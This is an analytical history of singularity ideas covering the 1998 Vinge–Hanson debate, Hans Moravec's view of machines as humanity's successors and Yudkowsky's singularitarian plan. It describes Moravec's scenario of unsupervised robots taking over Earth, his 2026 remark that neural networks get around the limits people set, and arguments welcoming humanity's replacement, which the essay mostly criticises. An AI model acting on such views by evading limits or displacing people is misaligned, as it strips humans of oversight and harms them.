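The economist Robin Hanson thought people rarely stuck to one part of Vinge's idea long enough to examine it. In 1998 he invited 34 people, including Good and Moravec, to comment. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and a two-week discussion followed on the extropians' list, according to Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*.

Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He doubted that human-level AI would lead at once to anything much smarter. He accepted that faster hardware would make such an AI think faster, but pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence and their cognitive scientists had not yet produced a higher level. He also argued that a superintelligence would not change the world overnight, because it would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and companies. Improvements might take decades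 or even centuries.

Vinge did not really answer the first point. He remarked that most people found human-level AI harder to believe in than the step beyond it, and described a scenario in which AI might fail to reach even human level. In it, the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, so each thousandfold increase in power adds the same fixed amount of effectiveness. He suggested that a shift from deterministic programming to more biological methods would be a sign that the scenario was wrong. Neural networks, which engineers train instead of writing out line by line, fit this description of biological methods fairly well.

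More's comparison with cognitive scientists is weaker than it looks, because cognitive scientists cannot copy a brain, edit it and run it again, as programmers could with a human-level AI. His point about the outside world was stronger, since a factory takes time to build however fast its designer thinks. In his long reply to the debate, Yudkowsky called More's objection "the best objection raised".

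Hanson objected that each improvement may take more work than the last. Suppose engineers need two years to double the speed of computers, and the computers then take over the research. If every doubling takes the same amount of work, the next one takes one year, the one after that six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years (2 + 1 + 0.5 and so on). But engineers usually make the easiest improvements first, and if each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, every doubling will take two years.

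Some history also supported Hanson, since computers had made engineers far more productive for decades without speeding up the progress of chips. In a message to the list, he disputed the idea that progress speeds up with the processors behind it, arguing that growth had accelerated over the last hundred thousand years without any change in the speed of human brains. Hal Finney answered that computers might still be too weak to have much effect. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) used historical trends to suggest that very fast growth might begin in about 150 years, though it left open whether a new technology could bring it sooner.

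The most common objection was to the word "unknowable". Hanson argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot grasp abstract ideas at all, whereas people can, and have learned a good deal about minds in general. The physicist Michael Nielsen observed that a prediction need not be certain. Before the American election of 1996, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but it was very probable. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence would keep the basic values its makers had given it, so anyone who knew those values could predict a great deal, even if the values were absurd, such as turning the universe into as many park benches as possible.

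Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he now defended a milder one, that progress after the Singularity would be "qualitatively less understandable" than before. He even came to think that the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human being's, with extraordinarily good intuition underneath. In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson (1998) was mostly satisfied with this and turned to the question of speed, where Vinge's answers satisfied him less. Nine days later, in *Singularity: Vinge responds* (Hanson, 1998), he gave up, complaining that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans" and would not defend Vinge's views on how soon or how fast this would happen.

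### Hope, fear and the avalanche

If people can know nothing about the world after the Singularity, they have no grounds for hope or fear. Giving each outcome equal odds does not solve the problem, because the odds then depend on how one lists the outcomes. Someone who lists "people flourish" and "people do not" gives the good outcome a probability of one half. If they then divide the second case into "people suffer" and "people die out", that probability falls to one third, even though they have learned nothing new.

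Vinge's hopes and fears came from his analogies. In 1993 he thought of how people treat animals and was afraid. In a 1996 essay attached to his replies in the debate, he thought instead of bacteria and corporations. Bacteria exchange genes so freely that losers often contribute to later solutions, and corporations can fail without killing their employees. He concluded that the future "need not be a cruel world". This is limited comfort, since a losing bacterium may still die even if it passes on its genes.

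Bostrom also objected that if nobody could anticipate how present actions would affect the world after the Singularity, there would be no reason to try to make it turn out well. Yet Vinge had written in 1993 that people are free to set the initial conditions. He compared the Singularity to an avalanche, which something small can trigger, and admitted that the right nudge might not be clear.

The two claims do not contradict each other, because the future can depend on how it begins even if nobody can predict it. But to choose well, people need to know at least that one beginning is safer than another. Vinge's strong claim rules out even that knowledge, which makes the freedom to choose a beginning useless. The milder claim allows it, since people may be able to tell which of two beginnings is more dangerous without being able to describe the world that follows.

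In practice Vinge relied on the milder claim. He hoped for a slow transition, which he thought would be "ever so much safer" than a fast one. If it came, he wrote, speculating about superhuman minds would be a matter of life and death. He was most afraid of a fast transition during an arms race. Two countries, each convinced that the first to reach superintelligence would win for good, would both take greater risks in the final hours. He wrote that this "might be a real extinction event". One of his main reasons to fear the Singularity was competition, which had also convinced him that it would come.

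In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005), Vinge later advised his audience to work out a variety of credible scenarios and watch for signs of each, rather than accept any single grand projection. He conceded that this would not cover every surprise.

Vinge was just as careful with Yudkowsky's more hopeful argument in the 1998 debate that the Singularity was both good and practically inevitable. He felt "great emotional resonance" with this but took that as a reason to be suspicious. He noted that many successful ideologies have told people that something is good and bound to happen, whether or not it was true.

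## Moravec: machines as humanity's descendants

Hans Moravec argued for the succession view, that machines would inevitably replace humanity and that this would be good because they would be humanity's descendants. Vinge distrusted any argument that something is both good and inevitable. I. J. Good had hoped for a machine docile enough to help people control it, but Moravec expected the machines to outgrow human control, as children outgrow their parents' control.

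He presented this view in *Mind Children* (1988), repeated it in interviews during the 1990s and took it further in *Robot* (1999). In *Mind Children* he promised "not oblivion" but a "postbiological" world in which humans' "artificial progeny" have replaced them. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, a New Atlantis essay subtitled "On the project to make human beings extinct", opens with this passage.

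The science fiction writer Charles Platt interviewed Moravec for *Wired* in 1995. The resulting article, *Superhumanism*, is especially useful because Platt kept raising objections and Moravec answered them. Platt also quotes Vinge, who compared Moravec with other technological optimists, called him "beyond their wildest extremes", and quickly added that this was praise.

### The forecast

Moravec first had to estimate how much computing a brain does. He started from the retina, because scientists understood it fairly well and he had spent years programming robots to see. Moravec's *Rise of the Robots*, a 1999 article, gives the calculation:

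1. The retina looks for edges and movement in about a million small regions of the image. It makes about ten detections a second in each, or 10 million a second in all.
2. A computer needs at least 100 instructions for one such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes about 1,000 million instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain weighs 1,500 grams, about 75,000 times as much as the retina's 0.02 grams of processing circuitry.
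4. Matching the whole brain therefore takes about 75 million MIPS, which Moravec rounded up to 100 million.

His figure in *Mind Children* had been ten times lower. The difference matters less than it seems, because computing power grew tenfold every few years.

The other half of the forecast was a curve showing how much computing power a given sum of money could buy over time. Moravec estimated that a typical personal computer of 1999 would have to become at least a million times more powerful to match a brain, which takes about 20 doublings. Computing power for a given price had doubled every two years before the 1980s, every 18 months during the 1980s and every year in the 1990s. He allowed 30 or 40 years to close the gap, which fits the two slower rates, whereas the 1990s rate would have closed it in only 20.

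He expected robots to reach human level by about 2040, in four generations:

| Generation | Approximate date | Computing power | Comparable animal | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2010 | 5,000 MIPS | Lizard | Does simple chores by following fixed programs |
| Second | 2020 | 100,000 MIPS | Mouse | Learns from reward and punishment signals |
| Third | 2030 | 5 million MIPS | Monkey | Rehearses its actions in a simulation of the world |
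| Fourth | 2040 | 100 million MIPS | Human | Reasons abstractly |

The calculation assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per gram as the retina, which may be badly wrong. It also estimates only the computing power needed, and somebody still has to find the right program. Moravec recognised the second problem. He wrote that if he was mistaken, people would one day find a skill that robots could not master even with enough computing power, but he saw no evidence of one yet.

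Moravec's doctoral supervisor, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought that machine intelligence depended almost entirely on the program, and that the right one could produce human-level intelligence on a 1960s computer running at one million instructions per second. Moravec later said that their disagreement was his main reason for writing for the public, according to the Chinese website Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026).

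Moravec was closer to the truth than McCarthy about the need for computing power, but he got the order of events wrong. He expected robots to learn to move and see first and to reason abstractly last, but AI programs could write essays and computer code while robots still struggled with ordinary housework. Moravec told his interviewer in 2026 that his latest robot vacuum cleaner was the first to do what he had expected of such machines in the 1980s.

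### From servants to wildlife

In Moravec's scenario, the robots begin as obedient servants. He told Platt that they would still be "in our thrall" while they learned everything they knew from people. He also expected them to be affectionate. He explained in Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* (about 1993) that a robot built to serve its owner would estimate what makes the owner happy and adjust its behaviour accordingly. If it described its own behaviour as it would describe another robot's, it would say it was being loving.

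Moravec expected that by about 2040 robots would do every job better than people, and whole companies would run without human employees. People would then have no wages, so he wanted to tax the companies and give everyone a pension for life. Governments could introduce this gradually by lowering the retirement age as machines took over more work, until people retired at birth. He admitted to Blair that this went against his "free-market reflexes", but he saw no point in giving people strong incentives to work when even their best efforts could not match a machine's. He also wanted international rules to make robot companies pay taxes to the people of any country where they settled. Poor countries could then live off their robots much as Kuwait lives off its oil.

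The Futurist (1999), reporting on *Robot*, described this as a long, idyllic retirement that might begin as early as 2050. But it added that Moravec thought robots would be so superior that people might end up like animals in a nature preserve, or like pets.

The pensions depend on the companies continuing to pay their taxes. Moravec wanted people to write the laws into the programs that run the companies. Platt asked whether the companies would look for loopholes, as human businesses do. Moravec replied that a malfunction might produce a "rogue corporation", which the law-abiding companies would suppress, by force if necessary. Antitrust laws would break up any company that became dangerously large.

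This reply covers companies that break the rules, but not companies that use a loophole, because they are following their programs exactly. If one company can profit from a loophole, its competitors probably can too, and soon no company may have a reason to enforce the law's original purpose.

The next stage takes place in space, which has plenty of minerals and sunlight and no rules about pollution or safety. A company looking for cheap materials would send a small colony of robots to the asteroid belt, and the colony would use local ores to build everything else, including more robots. At first people would control the company and, through it, the colony. But eventually some company would go out of business and leave its research division in space unsupervised. Moravec called the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

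These machines would compete for matter and energy until they had used up everything nearby. Moravec expected little open warfare, because "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces". Intelligence would be the most useful weapon, so the machines would turn more and more of their material into computers. He told Blair that machines in the interior, with no room to expand, would compete by having more interesting ideas than their neighbours. The whole region would become a "cyberspace", a dense mass of computers in which personalities could merge and split, and it would expand towards Earth.

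Moravec did not think humanity would last long after that. He told Platt that "the takeover" would be "swift and painless", because the machines would be so advanced that people would not know what had hit them. This might explain why it would be swift, but it is a weaker reason to expect no pain, since people can suffer from things they do not understand. The machines' reluctance to fight one another would not protect people, because it depends on each machine being strong enough to deter an attack, and people by then would be too weak to do so.

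### Why he welcomed the takeover

Moravec denied that any of this would be humanity's "demise". In *Robot* (Moravec, 1999), he called intelligent machines "children of our minds" that would grow from people, learn their skills and share their values. He told Platt that robots would not make people extinct any more than a new generation of children does to its parents.

The comparison is closest if people gradually stop having children, live out their lives and leave the world to machines. But parents normally die of old age or illness, and their children don't kill them for the inheritance. In Moravec's scenario, the machines take over while people are still alive and, by his own account, enjoying their retirement. Calling the machines "children" does not lessen the loss to people whose lives are cut short.

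It is also unclear why descent should matter so much. People might reasonably take comfort in successors that love, think and enjoy things as they do, whatever their origin. They would take far less comfort in human-built machines that did none of this, so the family comparison depends mostly on what the machines inherit.

Moravec also thought people would choose this future freely. He expected them to buy a robot that cleans the house, then one that learns, and then one that claims to be conscious and has only their interests at heart. He may well have been right about the household robots. But nobody buys the abandoned research division in space, and buying a cleaning robot does not mean agreeing to the takeover of Earth. People who refuse to buy any robot would lose the planet too.

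He had two other reasons. One was that something, such as a comet, an unstable Sun or an incurable disease, would eventually destroy humanity if it didn't change. The other was that human life had become repetitive. He asked Platt whether people wanted "more millennia of the same old human soap opera", and promised that greater minds would have far more interesting stories.

Both are better reasons for creating new kinds of minds than for letting them take Earth. Robots that stayed friendly could help people deflect a comet or move elsewhere. If the universe is as large as Moravec liked to point out, the machines could have their more interesting stories almost anywhere, so they would gain very little by taking Earth as well.

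### Can human values survive the competition?

Moravec's strongest reason for optimism was that he expected even very intelligent robots to keep many human values. Platt reports his reasoning that machine intelligence develops from its original programming, as a child develops from its parents' DNA.

The original programming would not be especially humane, however. The robots in space would descend from the equipment of a failed company. Their makers would have programmed them to obey the law, serve customers and produce things cheaply, and Moravec expected competitiveness to take over once nobody supervised them. The abandoned robots would also lack the years of care and correction that a child gets from the people around it.

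Even if the first machines did care about people, the competition would tend to remove any value that took up much of their resources. Suppose half of the machines use 5% of their resources in each round of growth to look after humanity, while the other half put everything into growth. The second group grows faster, so after 100 rounds it is about 170 times as large as the first, even if no machine changes its values.

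Moravec had an answer, although he did not present it as one. He said that preserving people in a simulation would use "very little" of the machines' resources. If it takes a billionth of a machine's resources, the machine would be at almost no disadvantage even after 100 rounds of competition. Human history might even be useful to machines that compete by having interesting ideas.

So some human values could survive, but only those that take few resources to satisfy. Keeping a record of human civilisation might need little matter or energy, but to leave Earth alone, the machines have to give up all its matter and the sunlight that reaches it. Moravec's scenario follows this pattern, since the machines keep a copy of humanity and take the planet.

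The machines might also agree to limit their competition, or one of them might become powerful enough to stop it. Either would give a better chance to values that use resources a machine could otherwise devote to spreading. But Moravec described a free competition, in which the winners are the machines that spread most successfully.

### An interest in ancestors

Moravec expected the machines to be curious about people for the same reason that people are curious about the origins of life. This is plausible, since even a machine without affection for people might want to know where it came from. But curiosity does not imply kindness, since biologists who study the origins of life are very interested in bacteria and still kill them in large numbers.

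The machines' interest matters more if they can bring people back. Moravec told Platt that they would be able to trace atomic events backwards in time and re-create human civilisation "down to the atomic level". They would need extremely precise information to do this, and even great computing power cannot make up for missing information. Heat and light carry traces of past events away from Earth at the speed of light, and machines travelling more slowly can never catch up. Small errors in the remaining information would also grow as the machines worked backwards.

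The excerpt from Moravec's unpublished book *The Age of Mind* that accompanies Blair's interview describes an easier method. As the cyberspace expands, it records everything it consumes, and the people inside continue their lives without noticing that they have become simulations. Moravec estimated that the matter of one human body could, at the physical limit, store the living worlds of a thousand galaxies. This method does not require reconstructing the past, but it saves only people alive when the machines arrive.

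It saves them only if a perfect copy of a person is that person. Moravec had argued since high school that it must be possible to replace a brain's neurons one at a time with artificial parts without the humanness disappearing at any point. In a later version, a robot surgeon removes the brain layer by layer and simulates each layer while the patient stays conscious. These examples make survival seem more plausible because the change is gradual, but they give less support to the idea that a copy made long after someone's death would be the same person.

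The copies would also depend completely on their owners. Moravec joked that the machines could use data compression to remove the "redundant stuff that isn't important", and the machines would decide what counted as important. They could run a pleasant version of someone's life, stop it halfway through, or run an unpleasant version thousands of times. Moravec expected them to re-create the human world many times. He concluded that people today are almost certainly living in one of these copies, because there would be many copies and at most one original. The conclusion follows only if such machines come to exist and take that much interest in their ancestors.

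### What had to go right

When Platt objected that the laws for robot companies seemed unstable, Moravec agreed. "It is unstable," he said. "Everything will depend on the way in which we create it." He thought that designing the machines and the laws that control them would be the most important thing humanity ever did, and that the best minds of the twenty-first century would work on it.

Moravec therefore expects people to have a comfortable retirement only if they first write good laws and build machines that obey them. This condition is demanding, and it resembles the built-in rules that Vinge expected competition to defeat. The condition also lasts only "for a while", as Platt puts it, until some company leaves its robots in space.

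Moravec did not say that the machines would be worthy descendants only if people designed them well. In his account, the succession begins where the laws stop working. *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his website for *Robot*, divides the subject similarly. The book "suggests arrangements" for living comfortably in an automated economy, and its final chapters speculate about how intelligent machines might later evolve.

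Moravec's own argument gives him a reason to extend the condition. If the machines' values come from their original programming, people who want good successors should take at least as much care over that programming as over the tax laws. They should also make sure that a bankrupt company shuts down its robots in space or that someone else takes charge of them. Moravec probably saw little point in this because he thought people could not control the outcome for long. He told Platt that people like himself were "like mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder". If so, the work of the century's best minds could only delay the outcome.

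### Weizenbaum and Penrose

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, objected to the succession view on moral grounds. According to Platt, he said that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. In 2026 Moravec recalled debating him in Germany before an audience that clearly sided with Weizenbaum. Weizenbaum had argued that Moravec was in effect talking about the genocide of biological humans, and Moravec remembered thinking that no species lasts forever.

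This is a poor answer to Weizenbaum, because the fact that every person eventually dies does not excuse killing one. Moravec could have said that genocide requires intent and that he was only making a prediction. But he also called his prediction good news and worked to bring about its early stages, so he would still have had to explain why people should help.

The mathematician Roger Penrose reviewed Moravec's ideas in *The New York Review of Books* and, according to Platt, twice used the word "horrific". Penrose is better known for his objection in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that human understanding involves something no computer can do, and that explaining it would require new laws of physics. In an interview that J. R. Molloy reposted to an email list as *Robots Rising* (2001), Moravec said that he had great respect for Penrose, but that Penrose had grabbed "the wrong end of the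 stick" about AI.

Moravec argued the point more fully in *Rise of the Robots*, where he wrote that machines could do whatever brains do if the brain's behaviour arises entirely from physical law and computers can simulate physical law. He saw no good evidence against either condition. Penrose accepted the first but denied the second. Moravec pointed out that scientists already simulated processes from car crashes to the forces between quarks. This leaves Penrose without an example of a physical process that a computer cannot simulate, though it does not strictly refute him, since he was thinking of undiscovered laws.

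Even if Moravec was right about what machines can do, they might not feel anything. When Platt pressed him on this, Moravec asked how anyone could prove that a robot was not conscious if it seemed conscious and said that it was. That is a fair question to ask someone who confidently denies that machines can be conscious, but anyone who wants machines to replace people needs some positive evidence that they are. Otherwise humanity might hand over the world to what Good called a "zombie world", in which nobody is conscious.

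### Moravec in 2026

Moravec stopped writing and speaking in public a few years after *Robot* appeared, and founded Seegrid, an industrial robot company. In April 2026 he agreed to talk to a journalist. The anonymous essayist Gwern, who had tried and failed to reach him, quickly compiled a list of questions, *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (Gwern, 2026). One was whether built-in law for robot companies still looks like a plausible way to align AI. Huxiu's account of the interview, published in Chinese in July, suggests that Moravec no longer thinks so.

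At 77, Moravec was retired and spent much of his day talking to ChatGPT about nuclear power and starship designs. He thought AI was roughly on the course he had predicted and would not take much longer. But he admitted one important mistake. He had expected people to write an advanced AI's mind in separate modules, each with particular abilities, to allow or forbid particular kinds of behaviour, and to decide every detail of the machine's motives. Neural networks instead develop their abilities from data, so in Huxiu's words they are grown rather than written.

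Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers who made this possible, worked on neural networks down the corridor from Moravec at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s, but Moravec did not take the networks seriously. He compared them to a cargo cult, in which people build an aeroplane out of bamboo and expect it to fly. He thought that imitating the brain's structure without understanding it would not reproduce the brain's behaviour, and he was astonished when ChatGPT appeared.

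Moravec did not expect limits on machines to work very well, because neural networks already find ways around the ones people set for them. He thought people would have to make way for the machines in any case.

This undermines the comfortable retirement, which depended on companies being unable to break the law. It also weakens the case for the succession, because Moravec had argued that robots would inherit human values through their programming. A network trained on an enormous amount of human writing has arguably absorbed more of human culture than any set of hand-written modules could, and in that respect it is more like a child. But it can learn to describe human values accurately without acting on them, as Moravec's own remark about evading limits suggests.

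Huxiu reports that Moravec still regards the replacement of people by AI as a natural change of generations and sees nothing wicked in it, though he accepts that it might end in conflict, as when Oedipus killed his father. He had little personal stake in this future, since even in the 1990s he had not expected to live long enough to transfer his mind to a machine. He also no longer wanted to, because it sounded uncomfortable and rather painful.

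### Defenders and critics in 2025 and 2026

Several recent critics treat Moravec as the source of attitudes now common among technology leaders. The journalist Webb Wright (2026), in *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity*, connects him with Elon Musk and the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen. Wright argues that a belief in humanity's "post-biological successors" helps explain why people keep building a technology they say might kill everyone.

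The evidence that these three men want machines to replace humanity is fairly thin. In 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat asked Thiel whether the human race should survive. After a long hesitation, Thiel said yes, then talked about people changing their hearts, minds and bodies. He was hoping that people will transform themselves, which doesn't require handing the world to robots. Andreessen's 2023 manifesto dismisses worries about existential risk, but Wright also describes it as giving humanity a destiny as master of the cosmos, which is nearly the opposite of making way for a successor.

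Musk sounds more like Moravec. Novak (2026), in *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview*, reports that Musk expects AI to exceed human intelligence within five years and humans to no longer be in charge of the world within ten. But Musk was making a forecast, and did not say that people should welcome these machines as their descendants. He has also endorsed a call for the leading AI companies to slow down, as Wright notes. Wright's article is better evidence that these men share Moravec's belief that superintelligence is coming than that they agree with him about what should happen to people afterwards.

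Ruby Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, names Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil as sources of a "techno-utopian dream" in which technology repairs the world and frees the mind from the body. This criticism applies to Moravec's promises of wealth, long life and uploaded minds, but it omits his most unusual view, that the future would still be good without people.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, comes much closer to defending that part. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that succession to digital intelligence or to augmented humans was inevitable. He argued that no single authority speaks for humanity, that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain power over time. He encouraged people to think positively about the change and suggested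 they could choose to regard the machines as their offspring.

Sutton's wording raises a problem that Moravec mostly avoided. If people can choose whether to regard the machines as offspring, the family relationship is partly an attitude, and adopting that attitude does not change how the machines will behave. Moravec needed the relationship to be a fact about the machines because he used it to predict that they would remember people kindly and bring them back.

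## The singularitarians and the case for haste

Moravec thought people could have no more effect on the future than mosquitoes pushing at a boulder, but Yudkowsky thought a few determined people could bring the Singularity forward by years, and that humanity's survival might depend on it. When he announced *Staring into the Singularity* on the extropians' list in November 1996, he gave readers an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

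Yudkowsky also promised that the essay would stress how incomprehensible smarter-than-human beings are and how futile it is to discuss life after the Singularity. Two weeks later, he explained why he still wanted to hurry towards it. People pursue most goals for the sake of other goals, as when someone crosses a room to get a tissue. He thought the chain should end in a goal that justifies itself, which would be the meaning of life. He had not found this goal, so his interim goal was to create minds that could find it.

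This is a reason to want the Singularity but hardly a reason to hurry, since people have lived without an answer to the question for thousands of years and can probably wait a few more years. By 1999 he was also arguing for haste, on the grounds that each year of delay meant losing something important and that delay might mean the Singularity never happened.

The announcement is safer evidence of Yudkowsky's views in 1996 than the essay, because a commenter on the Less Wrong list *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* could find no version of the essay older than an update from 2000.

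### From believers to activists

Mark Plus coined the word "singularitarian", according to the Alignment Forum's entry on the term, and Yudkowsky later recalled asking for ownership of it when he decided to build a movement. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky quotes the older definition, which covered anyone who advocated the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity. He narrowed the word to people who want the Singularity and work to bring it about. Vinge would have met the older definition but not obviously the new one, since he sometimes wished he could watch from a thousand years away.

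Yudkowsky assigned rough percentages to levels of activism. Helping when an opportunity came up counted as 25%, looking for opportunities as 50%, and planning and creating them as 80%. He conceded that many singularitarians were still waiting for something to do.

In April 1999, Yudkowsky started a mailing list for singularitarians. In *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he explained that people had complained that the extropians' list had too little practical discussion, too many poor messages, and nobody with the resources to act. He would approve each member of the new list himself. Because the movement had more brains than money, he was willing to relax his standards for "any random millionaire" who might be interested. A few days later, in *Singularitarians policy* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he added that the list would have no "lurkers" or "posters", only singularitarians.

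The rules excluded debate about ethics and about whether a future is desirable in principle. Members could briefly raise an ethical objection to a specific proposal, but could take longer arguments back to the extropians. This is a reasonable rule for a group that wants to get things done, but it assumes the group's project is worth doing. It also separates ethics from engineering, although deciding what goals to give an AI involves both.

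In March 1999 Yudkowsky recommended slogans such as "We will do it before our parents die of old age", because he thought anyone who wore one on a T-shirt would feel obliged to do it.

### The principles as a creed

*The Singularitarian Principles* lists nine principles. Yudkowsky treated four as part of the definition and five as descriptions of what most singularitarians believed. He insisted they were not articles of faith and that he had no authority over anyone. But he also wanted them to bind a community and let people say "Singularitarians believe", which is much of what a creed does. In October 2000 Elaine Walker praised an old version of the extropians' principles as easy to remember and chant. Yudkowsky replied by recommending his own, and noticed while looking through them that they needed revision.

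The most hopeful principle is Apotheosis, the prospect that every human being could grow endlessly in intelligence, strength of personality and length of life. Yudkowsky wrote that this could never be promised, but that if it came true, it would permanently end death, poverty, cruelty and everything else he thought wrong with the world. He said that working towards it freed him from the ordinary guilt of living comfortably while others suffer. With so much to gain, most other good causes look small, and anything that reduces the chance of success is hard to justify.

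Globalism requires singularitarians to share the fate of everyone else. Suppose someone wants to be the first person to upload their mind into a computer, expecting to win control of the universe. They are working towards a Singularity, but Yudkowsky would call them a posthumanist. He compared "singularitarian" to "libertarian", which does not fit a person who wants liberty only for themselves. A singularitarian may hope to become a god, but must believe that everyone else can become one too.

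He expected this to be true in any case, because the forces involved would be too powerful for differences between people to matter, like a tidal wave washing across a pond. That is a reason to doubt that a few people will win while the rest lose, but it doesn't rule out everyone losing. Someone who expects the Singularity to exterminate humanity can satisfy the principle, as long as they expect to die too.

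Under the heading of Solidarity, Yudkowsky argued that all of humanity faces the same choice. Sooner or later someone will create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and people can only choose which comes first. He preferred the superintelligence, because "at least intelligence can have conscience". He thought people could not avoid the choice by staying as they are, because even evolution would eventually produce something smarter.

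He supported this with the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that the universe is old and vast but shows no sign of other civilisations. If a species could last indefinitely with minds like ours, he reasoned, some earlier one would have done so and spread as far as Earth. But a species with a helpful superintelligence could have spread even more easily, so the paradox is just as much a problem for the future he hoped for. He admitted that he could think of no outcome that explained the paradox.

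As in 1998, he was prepared to accept humanity's death if it produced something greater. He called this a "Shiva-Singularity" and thought it less pointless than dying of old age or in a war. But he found it far less attractive than Apotheosis and recommended it only if nothing better was possible.

Nonsuppression forbids singularitarians to ban or sabotage technologies they fear. Yudkowsky gave four reasons:

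- A ban in the democracies would leave the technology to terrorists and rogue states.
- Some technologists feared AI and put their hopes in nanotechnology, while others felt the opposite. If each group tried to stop the other, both would lose.
- Fear of technology spreads, so a law against nanotechnology would soon lead to laws against AI.
- People are too often wrong about the future to trust themselves with this kind of power. Nanotechnology might even turn out to be necessary for building the computers that AI needs.

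He made an exception for anyone who attacked first, and he favoured stopping dangerous technologies from spreading once they existed, as with nuclear weapons.

The extropians argued about how far to take this in August 1999, in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*. One writer said that the race was too important to worry about good sportsmanship. Another answered that it might be too important not to, because assassinating a leading nanotechnologist would drive away every possible ally, remove the person best able to limit the damage if something went wrong, and invite attacks on AI researchers. These are good reasons not to assassinate anyone, but they apply much less well to an open, lawful attempt to slow a technology down.

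### The plan

Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, released his plan to the public on 1 January 2000. The 2010 target assumed that work would start soon, and in the plan itself Yudkowsky called 2005 preferable. He thought a seed AI was too big a job for any one project with a realistic budget, so he wanted an entire industry to do most of the work:

1. Singularitarians would publish a basic AI framework, and a new programming language to go with it, as open-source software that anyone could use and improve.
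2. Companies would adopt the AI because it made software cheaper to write and debug. Information technology accounted for half of all capital spending in the United States, so even modest savings would be worth a lot of money.
3. The industry would then improve the AI for its own reasons, and its demand for computing power would encourage manufacturers to build faster machines.
4. A dedicated team would use the results to build the seed AI and run it on rented supercomputers.

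He preferred this market to others because an AI that works on software is also a step towards one that can rewrite itself. The precedent he cited was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had come up with new ideas in areas from games to chip design.

A non-profit Singularity Institute would pay for the first prototype and the final project. He estimated that it needed about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years. Without any money, he knew of at least three people who might volunteer part-time. (The real Institute, once it existed, dropped the open-source plan in favour of a small private team.)

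He expected opposition and planned to get around it. He thought the project should keep copies of its work in several countries, be ready to move to Australia or China, and if necessary go underground, with anonymous programmers sending in encrypted code. He was more cautious about the economy and wanted to favour uses such as education over those that would cause mass unemployment.

He defined failure as any event that sterilises the Earth and destroys all intelligent life in the solar system, which would rule out a Singularity for good. A war that killed billions would "probably count as at least a partial failure". By this definition, an AI killing every human and surviving would not be a complete failure, because the AI would be intelligent life. He added that most singularitarians wanted to share the Singularity with as many people as possible, but his definition reflects his greatest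 fear, a war that left no intelligent life.

If nanotechnology came first, he hoped that a few people could survive in space stations designed in advance. He also wanted programmers to design a seed AI that could make up for its stupidity with the enormous speed of computers built by nanotechnology. In case of nuclear war, he thought singularitarians should store what they knew about AI somewhere likely to survive, to give humanity better odds in the next race.

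### The argument for haste

The reasons for the plan are scattered over several years of messages and web pages. Put together, they make the following argument:

1. A war fought with nanotechnology is the most likely way for humanity to be destroyed.
2. At the current rate of progress, it will come before superintelligence does.
3. Only a superintelligence can prevent it for good.
4. Meanwhile about 150,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence could save them.
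5. A superintelligence can have a conscience, whereas a weapon cannot.
6. People should therefore create a superintelligence as fast as possible.

The last step needs at least one more premise, that hurrying does not make the superintelligence much more dangerous.

### The race with nanotechnology

Many people who worried about nanotechnology imagined "grey goo", tiny machines that copy themselves until they have consumed everything. In November 1999 Yudkowsky dismissed this, arguing that any half-sane designer could prevent it. He was worried about war instead. Reading about the two world wars had convinced him that countries would develop nanotechnological weapons and use them, since real wars "are fought with every possible tool".

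Armies have not always used the weapons they had. Those that fought in Europe in the Second World War had large stocks of poison gas but mostly kept it off the battlefield. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky accepted that the Cold War had stayed cold, but he attributed this to built-in limitations of nuclear weapons that nanoweapons would lack. He expected powerful organisations to race for the technology and then use it for blackmail or attack, while others tried to seize control of it. He admitted that he found it "difficult to visualize the specific descent into chaos", which is a serious weakness because his case for haste depended on that premise.

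To find his deadline, Yudkowsky estimated when each technology would arrive at the current rate if none of the others came first. In July 1999 he put nanotechnology at 2015 and AI at 2020. By the time of the plan, he had moved nanotechnology to 2010 or earlier and left AI at 2020. AI was about ten years behind, but he thought it would be relatively easy to speed up with more money and programmers. He did not expect the uploading of human minds, which some extropians preferred, until 2040, and he saw no hope of making up thirty years. In March 1999 he had given humanity no more than a 30% chance of surviving.

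Given these dates, delaying nanotechnology by ten years would have helped as much as getting AI ten years sooner. He rejected delay because he thought bans would fail and would spread to AI. He might have been right, but even a temporary ban could have been useful.

A list member called den Otter agreed with Yudkowsky about the danger but about almost nothing else. He told Yudkowsky that a nanotechnological war would not necessarily kill everyone, and that people needed a spacecraft to escape. When Yudkowsky said that people were in no position to be choosy about the kind of superintelligence they got, den Otter replied that they had to be. He argued that a rational person would do almost anything to delay the Singularity until he could become superintelligent himself.

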